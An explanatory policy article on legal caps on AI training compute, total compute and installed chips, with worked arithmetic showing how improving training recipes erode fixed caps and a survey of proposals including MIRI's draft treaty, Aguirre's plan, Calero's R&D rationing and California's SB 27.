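# Caps on AI training runs, total compute and installed chips when software keeps improving

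## What each cap limits and what better training recipes change

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used for artificial intelligence. A government can impose one on companies in its jurisdiction, or several states can agree on one by treaty. The cap can apply to training a single model, to all the computation a developer or country uses over some period, or to the number of AI chips in existence. People who propose caps mostly want to prevent AI systems from becoming dangerously capable, or to gain time before they do. But researchers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same amount of computation, so a cap that limits capability when it takes effect may no longer do so a few years later.

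### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which use very large collections of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, checks how far off the outputs are, and adjusts the weights a little. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of text, images or audio. Post-training then refines it with smaller, more targeted data and with rewards for good answers. Using the finished model is called inference.

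Both training and inference run on AI chips, which can do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training can run on a cluster of only a few. But when a system has hundreds of millions of users, its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

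A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

### Why governments reach for compute

Most people who want to limit dangerous AI would rather limit capability directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, states this preference in the notes to its draft treaty. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists, and someone may have copied it.

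Training compute is known much earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, and that developers already do this to budget for the run. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the customer's data or code.

The other attraction is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set compute against the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Copying a dataset or an algorithm is easy, and the original owner still has it afterwards. A chip is an object that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power, and very few companies can manufacture one. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the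 most advanced logic chips in them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that this work requires. (China has a supply chain of its own in the making, as Scher and colleagues concede.)

Compute is a convenient but rough measure of risk. It correlates loosely with how well a model predicts its test data, which correlates loosely with useful abilities, which in turn correlate loosely with risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should examine. A cap prohibits what they would have regulators examine, so it relies much more on the same rough measure.

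### Three caps and the arithmetic that links them

A per-run cap limits the FLOP used to train any one model. The MIRI draft sets one at 10^24 FLOP. A per-run cap alone doesn't limit the number of runs or the compute used for inference, so a developer can train a thousand models just under the cap.

A cumulative cap limits the total FLOP that a company, a country or the whole world uses, either per year (an annual budget) or with no end date (a lifetime budget). Whoever holds the budget decides whether to use it on one large run or many small ones. The cap's effect depends heavily on which compute counts. A budget that counts only final training runs doesn't limit the rest of a developer's R&D compute, which includes the work of AI research agents and the experiment compute used to test new methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, R&D accounts for most of AI companies'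 compute spending.

An installed-stock cap limits the AI chips that exist or are in service. Chips differ in speed, so the natural unit is the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip with twice that speed counts as two. A cap on the number of chips would be weaker, since total speed would rise with every new chip generation. Training and inference use the same hardware, so a stock cap limits both. For scale, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026.

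One identity connects the three:

chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time = FLOP

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

MIRI's own estimate makes a good worked example. Its draft treaty lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, which raises the question of how far a cheat could get with one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the answer as 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The assumptions are 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs about twice as fast as at 16-bit, and 50 percent utilisation, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic. So:

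- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- Time needed: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

The same cluster would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and 200 years to perform 10^26. The training time changes in proportion to each input. With 16-bit arithmetic, the 730-day run would take four years, and with 160 chips it would take 73 days. At the 1.5-million-chip site it would take eleven minutes, if the operators could keep every chip working on it at the same utilisation.

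The identity also shows which caps imply others. A cap on installed chips also limits annual compute, since sixteen H100s deliver at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year on these assumptions. An annual compute cap in turn limits the size of any run that starts and finishes within the year. The reverse does not hold. Under a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP alone, that largest data centre could complete some 47,000 permitted runs a year. A cap on installed chips also does not limit lifetime compute, because the chips and their replacements add FLOP for as long as they run.

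### Recipes, software efficiency and effective compute

What a FLOP achieves depends on the recipe, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn compute into a model. The arithmetic above ignores this and treats all FLOPs as equally useful. The recipe includes the network's architecture, the rule for adjusting its weights, the choice between a larger model and more data, the filtering of that data, and all of post-training.

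OpenAI used the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, from 2020, and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A per-run cap set at GPT-3's training compute would have permitted both. Capability can also rise while training compute falls, as with GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

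Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain from better training recipes comes from better data rather than new algorithms. One such technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. Distillation is a problem for a per-run cap because the teacher may have been trained years earlier, before any cap existed.

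Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model performance p as a function of the compute budget b, p = f(b). The function improves over time, so the same budget yields higher performance next year than it does now. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates this improvement both as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in the capability achieved with a fixed budget. Under a cap, the best legal model therefore keeps getting better, and a given dangerous capability can sooner or later be reached within the limit. Barnett adds that it can eventually be reached on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

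Software efficiency, written S, measures how much a FLOP achieves under the current training recipe, relative to a base year in which S = 1. It is based on what researchers call a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a new recipe's gain as f if training with C/f FLOP matches what the old recipe achieves with C. If the current recipe needs a tenth of the compute to match the base-year recipe, S is 10.

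Effective compute, written E, is the FLOP multiplied by the software efficiency in force when the developer spent them:

E = S × C

A run of 10^24 FLOP at S = 10 has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, meaning it produces a model as strong as 10^25 FLOP would have produced in the base year. For the cheat with sixteen H100s, a model that used to take 730 days takes 73 days at S = 10 and about a week at S = 100. The cheat needs no additional chips, so the cluster is as legal as before.

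S is much less well defined than C. It can only be defined relative to a measure of performance, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. S also varies between developers, since some have better recipes than others in the same year, and it can vary with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the architecture behind most leading models today, with the older LSTM network. Epoch AI reads those experiments as showing that the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If something similar holds for large runs, a cap that keeps runs small also reduces the benefit of new recipes, and using a single S for all scales overstates what people under the cap can do.

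So regulators can measure physical compute (C), but capability depends on effective compute (E). Capping E instead would fix this mismatch in principle, but inspectors can count chips and hours and have no comparable way to measure software efficiency (S).

### Ceiling, slower growth or delay

Once a cap holds C constant, E can rise only through S. The cap's effect then depends on how S changes, and "it restrains AI" could mean any of three outcomes.

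The most ambitious goal for a cap is a ceiling, a level of capability that nobody under the cap ever reaches. A constant compute cap C sets a ceiling only if software efficiency S stops rising, either because researchers run out of improvements or because the law also restricts their research. Otherwise, regulators have to keep lowering C as fast as S rises. Heim and Koessler describe this kind of adjustment for thresholds, which would keep the threshold matched to a fixed level of capability.

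A cap can instead slow growth, so that capability keeps rising without an upper limit but at a lower rate. Without a cap, growth in both C and S raises E, and C has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A per-run cap stops that growth, but S can keep growing. Whether S also slows depends on how much compute it takes to find a better recipe and whether the cap limits that compute. A per-run cap barely limits experiments, but a stock cap or a budget that counts all R&D compute does.

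The third outcome is delay, measured as the number of years between when a given capability would have arrived and when it does. Slower growth always causes delay, and the delay is longer for higher levels. But delay can also happen without a lasting slowdown. If a country loses half its chips once and then expands at its old pace, it reaches every later level late by the same interval. On a graph of E over time with a logarithmic scale, a ceiling is a line that flattens out, slower growth is a line with a gentler slope, and a pure delay is the old line shifted to the right.

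Saying that a cap delays AI by five years is therefore incomplete without saying which level of capability it delays. MIRI distinguishes two levels that a treaty might try to prevent. One is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The other is any AI more capable than existing models, which might be the concern of someone worried about jobs. A cap could let AI gradually surpass today's models and still prevent superintelligence. Nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take under any training recipe, so MIRI set its limit well below the compute used for frontier models.

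## What treaties, laws and policy plans would cap

None of the caps described here is in force. Most are drafts by researchers and campaigners, one is a bill that reached the California legislature in December 2026, and one is a US export rule that the government withdrew before companies had to comply. Nearly everyone who drafted a limit on training or research knew that training recipes keep improving. Some would let an agency lower the limit later. Others would ban the research that produces better recipes or ration the compute it uses.

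### Caps on a single training run

A draft treaty for a global compute cap, published in November 2023, would require countries to ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. Countries would also regulate systems above a lower Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, and the developers of those systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so existing models above the Moratorium Threshold would also be taken out of service.

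The drafters expected dangerous AI to need less compute over time, because of better algorithms and tricks such as new prompting techniques. Their remedy is a conference. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a new international agency could adjust both lines. The first article defines "algorithmic improvement", but no later article restricts it. Researchers could keep publishing better recipes, and the cap would hold capability down only if the diplomats lowered it fast enough. (The draft also bans human-level AI whatever compute it takes, but nobody can test a model for that before training it.)

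Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, starts from a limit a thousand times higher. His example, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, would ban any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100s at their top 16-bit speed would reach the speed limit, and a cluster that fast would reach the training limit in 116 days. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the limit, and within about a year it would require them to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency would later take over the limits and could lower them to compensate for better algorithms.

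The most useful part of Aguirre's scheme may be its definition of training compute. It includes every computation whose result could have changed the finished model, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. Data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any teacher model all count. If a developer distils a small model from a teacher that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the teacher's training uses nine-tenths of the small model's allowance. At least on paper, this closes the distillation loophole in an ordinary per-run cap.

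Under the same definition, failed models that a developer trains and discards don't count towards the total for the model it keeps. A company could therefore run any number of experiments in search of a better recipe, as long as the final model stayed under 10^27 FLOP. Because software keeps improving, Aguirre's cap needs the agency to keep lowering the limit, and the 2023 draft needs its annual conference for the same reason.

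### MIRI's limits on training

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 returns to 10^24 FLOP and adds several smaller limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers must declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance. Inspectors monitor the run and can pause it.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model, including a model that predates the agreement.
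- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitoring system.

A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost about a million dollars. The limit is somewhat below the compute used for two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5 × 10^24). People could keep using both, because the draft exempts models that predate the agreement. This makes the separate post-training limit important, since without it a developer could keep improving a large old model. The draft also allows exceptions in areas such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

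The agreement doesn't limit the number of chips in the world. It would have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and check what large clusters are doing. Monitored data centres could keep serving existing models to customers. The system is probably weakest at detecting small clusters, since MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor ones as small as 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. MIRI imagines that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data seem to show a faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more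 compute than either of the two near-frontier models took to train.

The draft therefore lets the parties revise the thresholds during negotiations and afterwards. The United States and China would lead a small Executive Council, and the draft limits how many parties must consent to a change so that the agreement can respond quickly. This is more realistic than an annual conference of all the world's governments, though it still depends on two rivals agreeing that the thresholds have become too loose.

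### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Besides providing for revision, MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcement would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

Nobody can choose a sensible FLOP limit while training algorithms and data are changing. The main forecasting tool is the scaling law, a measured relationship between pre-training compute and how well a model predicts its test data. A scaling law holds only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed. Researchers can't currently make solid predictions about what 10^24 FLOP can produce, but MIRI thinks they perhaps could if a halt had actually stopped progress on algorithms and data.

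The research ban would also change what inspectors look for. In a monitored run, the developer would probably have to use methods from a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement. Inspectors would flag any newer algorithm as evidence that somebody had broken the ban. Under this plan, software efficiency would stay roughly where it was when the agreement took effect, at least for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

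MIRI calls the result a gamble, and it involves two bets. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP, the most a developer may use without monitoring, is not enough even with whatever people discover illegally afterwards. To match the largest legal run, an unmonitored run would need training methods a hundred times more efficient than the approved ones. If efficiency tripled each year, open research would achieve that in a little over four years. A secret programme would presumably be slower, but nobody knows by how much. Secret clusters would make the second bet riskier, because their owners could use more than 10^22 FLOP and any training methods they liked.

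The ban also becomes harder to enforce as AI gets better at research. Human researchers can be interviewed, and some may report a secret project. If models that can do AI research are widely available, a project needs fewer people. This is one reason MIRI wants the cap well below the frontier.

People who want slower AI disagree about whether a research ban is feasible. Felipe Calero, whose own plan is described below, expects very large enforcement costs and political trouble from any attempt to restrict what companies, startups and academics may study. MIRI could reply that without the ban, its compute limit would have to keep falling until inspectors had to look for clusters that fit in a garage. Both concerns seem right to me.

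### Rationing the compute for research

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), Calero, writing as felipecalerof, proposes instead to keep research legal but cap the total compute each AI company may use for R&D each year. By his figures, final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, though these figures rest mainly on one estimate for one company in one year. If only individual runs were capped, a company could still use the other nine-tenths to look for better training methods.

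Calero adds two further layers. The first is a tax on R&D compute that rises steeply as a company approaches the cap, with an exemption for small developers. He thinks a hard cap suits dangers that appear suddenly at some level of capability, while a tax suits harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption. As better recipes make each FLOP of research more valuable, companies will be willing to pay more tax to use it, so the tax will gradually restrain them less unless the government raises the rate. The hard cap would still limit them to the same amount of compute, however much they were willing to pay.

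The other layer is a backstop cap on each training run. Without it, a company could use its whole annual allowance on a single run. A large run is also harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments are.

Calero would count the FLOP of every R&D activity, including failed runs, which is compute that Aguirre's definition leaves out. He doesn't give a number for the cap. It could rise on a schedule, and a company could earn a larger allowance by winning approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. He wants to slow growth without setting a permanent ceiling, to allow more time in what he calls critical windows, the ranges of capability in which preparation does the most good.

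The plan has weaknesses, several of which Calero acknowledges. A company could split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, unless the law counts them as one. Companies also learn from published research and from one another, so a cap on each company may not slow the field, and Calero concedes that a field-wide cap might be necessary. A uniform company cap also restrains only the leaders, which lets the others catch up.

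### Reserving most chips for other work

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, covers an international deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers the US government four options. The first is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group notes that companies might still generate data for later training, and that human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

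The second option is less drastic. Companies would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to find a better training method would be paying for work its competitors could also use.

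Serving customers could also help a company find better training recipes. It might train on its customers' conversations, or pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and then buy the data back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. These conditions matter more than they appear to, because better data may account for much of the improvement in recipes.

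The other two options don't cap compute. Under one, companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would limit risk directly, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. To account for improving recipes under the compute shares, the group proposes measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and tightening the shares if progress is too fast.

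Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a single cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. Their main example is 15 percent from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. The cap would cover any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and an independent auditor would check each company's figures. They don't think a year is enough, and they want governments to use it to put something more durable in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

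The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Policy would push compute and talent from that research towards uses such as inference and new applications only when companies cross a threshold.

### A share of the chips or a fixed amount

Calero would cap the amount of compute, while Larsen and Dean would cap a share of it. The two limits can be equal on the day they take effect and then diverge very quickly, because AI companies keep adding chips.

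Take a company with a million H100-equivalents that devotes 64 percent of them to capabilities R&D, the proportion in Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure. Before the cap, it has 640,000 chips on this work. A 15 percent share cap cuts that to 150,000, and so does an amount cap of 150,000. As the company grows, its allowance changes as follows:

| Company's total chips | R&D chips under a 15% share cap | R&D chips under an amount cap |
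|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 2 million | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 million | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| 8 million | 1,200,000 | 150,000 |

Once the company has about 4.3 million chips, the share cap allows as much capabilities research as the company did before the law. Each of those chips also achieves more, because the recipes have improved in the meantime. An amount cap stops the growth of C, so effective compute (E = S × C) can grow only through S, whereas a share cap lets both grow. A share cap cuts the compute for capabilities research once, and after that it can grow as fast as the company can buy chips.

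A share cap gives companies a reason to buy more chips. To add one research chip under a 15 percent cap, a company needs between six and seven new chips in total, and it can earn money from the rest by serving customers. If idle chips count towards the total, the company can add research chips even without customers for the rest.

Share caps have some practical advantages. A company can't escape one by splitting in two, since each half faces the same percentage. Legislators also don't have to work out how many FLOP are dangerous, and the companies keep most of their revenue. But AI Futures Project sees a serious weakness in a constant share, because most of the extra time comes while capabilities are relatively low. Time is most valuable later, when the risks are higher and the AI systems can help with safety research. A regulator could fix this by lowering the percentage each year, which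 would make the share cap work more like an amount cap.

### California's SB 27

A share cap may soon come to a vote. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of the bill's cap. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but are quite critical of the drafting.

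A California bill would limit the share of its compute that a "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier AI R&D from 1 April 2027. This R&D includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past twelve months. Becker said it would cover the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

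SB 27 also includes a waiting period, again of unspecified length. After last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer would have to wait before using the model to automate its own frontier research. The developer could still evaluate the model or sell access to it in the meantime.

The bill gives the state some room to respond as software improves. Focal News reports that California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also restrict the pace of progress in other ways. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets these powers as possibly including absolute limits on capability. Such limits would go well beyond a share cap, but the office would have to choose to impose them.

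The bigger problem is that the cap and the waiting period exempt models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less, so a company could do its research with those. After a tenfold improvement in training recipes, the exemption would cover models as strong as those that used to take almost 10^26 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for a new exempt model to beat the older, larger models still available during a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

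The $1 billion test has a similar flaw, because it counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. The law might no longer cover a company that moved its research to smaller models. Startups could also do research with the large developers' newest models, without the waiting period and without using up any company's allowance, and the large developers might then get the results. With a fixed threshold, better training methods can make the permitted models stronger, as in MIRI's treaty, and under SB 27 they can also move work out of the regulator's view.

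The bill's future is uncertain. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026), the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, which leaves less than three months before the cap is supposed to start. Congress might also block it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

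### Limits on chips in each country

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to a cap on installed chips. It set no limit for the United States and 18 close allies. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could import essentially no chips. Most other countries each got an allocation through 2027, equal in total speed to about 50,000 H100s.

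Countries could get more chips than their initial allocations. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count against the allocations, and a government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. Approved companies could also build data centers under separate limits that didn't draw on the country allocations. An approved cloud company based in the United States or an allied country could place up to a quarter of its AI computing power outside that group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

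These location rules capped the share of a company's chips that could be in a given place, so a company could install more chips in India by installing more in Texas. The rule allocated chips between countries but did not limit how many TSMC could make or how many an American company could run at home, so the world total could keep growing. Its purpose was to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, and it would have been poorly suited to slowing AI down everywhere.

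Even the fixed national allocations were large compared with the draft treaties' limits. On the same assumptions as MIRI's 730-day example, 50,000 H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for one run at Aguirre's limit or about 1,600 at MIRI's. The rule measured only chip speed, so a country at its limit could still train stronger models each year as training methods improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule.

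A real cap on the world's stock of chips would have to limit chip production or data centre construction everywhere. Calero opposes both. He argues that a moratorium on data centres would harm customers as much as research, and would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and poses little of the risk that worries him. He thinks restricting chip factories would do even more collateral damage.

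## The arithmetic of a fixed cap when recipes improve anyway

Suppose first that a cap has no effect on research, and that software efficiency S grows by the same factor r every year, so that S(t) = r^t after t years. Real progress is less regular, and a cap that took experiment compute away from researchers might well slow it. But the assumption shows how much a cap can do just by limiting compute.

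Nobody knows r precisely. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. A survey in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its writer's best guess as 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The values 3, 10 and 60 therefore cover most of the plausible range.

### A fixed limit on each run

Under a per-run cap of C, the best legal model in year t has an effective compute of

E(t) = C × r^t

At r = 3, S reaches 243 after five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP is then equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^26 base-year FLOP. If the base year is 2025, a legal run in 2030 would be in the range of the largest runs of 2025.

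To hold capability constant, the government has to lower the limit as fast as S rises, so that C(t) = C(0) ÷ r^t.

| Yearly factor r | Effective compute of a 10^24 FLOP run after five years | Time in which the limit must halve | Time for the limit to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10^29 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 60 | 7.8 × 10^32 | 2 months | 1.1 years |

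The last column matters because a cap can't shrink forever. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident, but enforcement would get difficult well before a cap fell that low. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, the sixteen H100s that its draft leaves unmonitored perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. At r = 3, a shrinking cap would fall to that level in under eight months, and inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters. After about three years, the cap would fall to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in a year. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

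A cap that starts higher takes longer to fall to 10^22 FLOP. From 10^27 FLOP, it takes 10.5 years at r = 3, five years at r = 10 and less than three years at r = 60. But the higher cap also allows a thousand times more effective compute for the whole period, and nobody knows whether that is still safe.

A per-run cap also changes who reaches a given capability first. Pilz and colleagues point out that, without a cap, the biggest spenders tend to reach new dangerous capabilities first, which leaves some time to build defences before smaller developers catch up. If a training run at the cap cost only a million dollars, the cap would remove most of that lead. If a better recipe then made a dangerous capability achievable within the cap, anyone with the recipe and a million dollars could train a model that had it.

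### A fixed stock of chips

A stock cap fixes the combined speed of all chips, so at constant utilisation they perform the same number of FLOP, F, every year. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, F is about 3.1 × 10^27. The effective compute from a year's work is F × r^t, so it grows at the same rate as under a per-run cap.

The largest single model depends on how long a run can usefully last. In principle a developer could keep every chip on one run for a decade. But a run mostly keeps the recipe it starts with, and a competitor who starts later has a better one. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out the best compromise for a developer who wants the strongest possible model by a deadline T. In their model, waiting can bring cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better software. Under a stock cap only the software matters, since faster chips use up more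 of the cap. Their method then gives:

- A run from time s to time T performs F × (T − s) FLOP.
- Its effective compute is r^s × F × (T − s).
- Starting later improves the recipe but shortens the run. The two effects balance when T − s = 1 ÷ ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The best run length is about eleven months at r = 3, five months at r = 10 and three months at r = 60. The stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could then support runs of up to 2.8 × 10^27, 1.4 × 10^27 or 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A stock cap therefore implicitly caps each run, and faster software progress lowers that limit in physical FLOP because developers gain more by waiting for better software before they start. Effective compute still rises, because the strongest model at time T has E = r^T × F ÷ (2.72 × ln r), where only r^T changes over time.

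Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, when software improves threefold a year and hardware also gets cheaper.

Developers don't really plan their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the model with data on 95 past runs and finds that the average run used a GPU that was two and a half years out of date. A developer timing a run to get better hardware would have little reason to use such an old GPU. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with all but the tightest of the model's upper bounds. In a comment on the post, an Epoch researcher says that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downsides of releasing late, but still expects a limit of around a year to roughly hold.

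The objections about hardware matter less under a stock cap, which takes hardware progress out of the calculation. A more serious problem is that developers can switch to new methods mid-run, as members of EleutherAI, an open research group, pointed out to the post's author. If developers can keep updating the recipe, or start from an earlier model, longer runs become worthwhile and the implicit limit loosens.

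The largest run can also keep growing for a while after the stock of chips is frozen. Frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At r = 3, a developer whose runs last three months could extend them to eleven, and could also move chips from serving customers to training. Once the developer has used up these one-off gains, its largest run stops growing in physical FLOP and improves only through its recipe.

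Training a given model takes fewer chips each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 but only about 1,000 two years later, assuming training efficiency triples each year. If that rate continued, then a little under six years after 2022, sixteen H100s could train the model in the same amount of time. A fixed stock of 10,000 H100s could then be split into hundreds of clusters, each able to train the model.

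### A lifetime budget

A finite total of FLOP for all time doesn't limit what people can build, because each FLOP yields more effective compute the later a developer uses it. A developer who saves a whole budget B for t years and then uses it on one run gets an effective compute of B × r^t, where r is the factor by which software efficiency grows each year.

The developer doesn't even have to sit and wait. Suppose it has a lifetime budget of 10^27 FLOP and each year spends half of what remains on a single new model. The budget never runs out. The runs halve in size every year, but at r = 3 each remaining FLOP achieves three times as much, so effective compute grows by half each year:

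| Year | FLOP spent on that year's run | Effective compute of that run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^28 |

The same approach works for any spending plan in which the runs shrink by a smaller factor than r each year, as long as progress lasts. By year ten the recipe is 59,000 times as efficient as at the start, and it is an open question whether recipes can improve that much at ever smaller scales. Under an annual budget without carry-over, the developer gets the same number of FLOP each year, as with a fixed stock of chips, so their effective compute again grows by a factor of r each year.

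### How much time a fixed cap gains

If recipes keep improving by a steady factor of r a year, no fixed cap in FLOP or chips sets a ceiling on capability, but a cap does slow growth. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 5r a year without a cap and by r with a cap on runs or chips.

How much time this gains depends heavily on r. Take a level of capability that needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's best model, and a per-run cap set exactly at today's largest run:

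| Yearly factor r | Years to reach the level without a cap | Years with the cap | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 years |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6 months |

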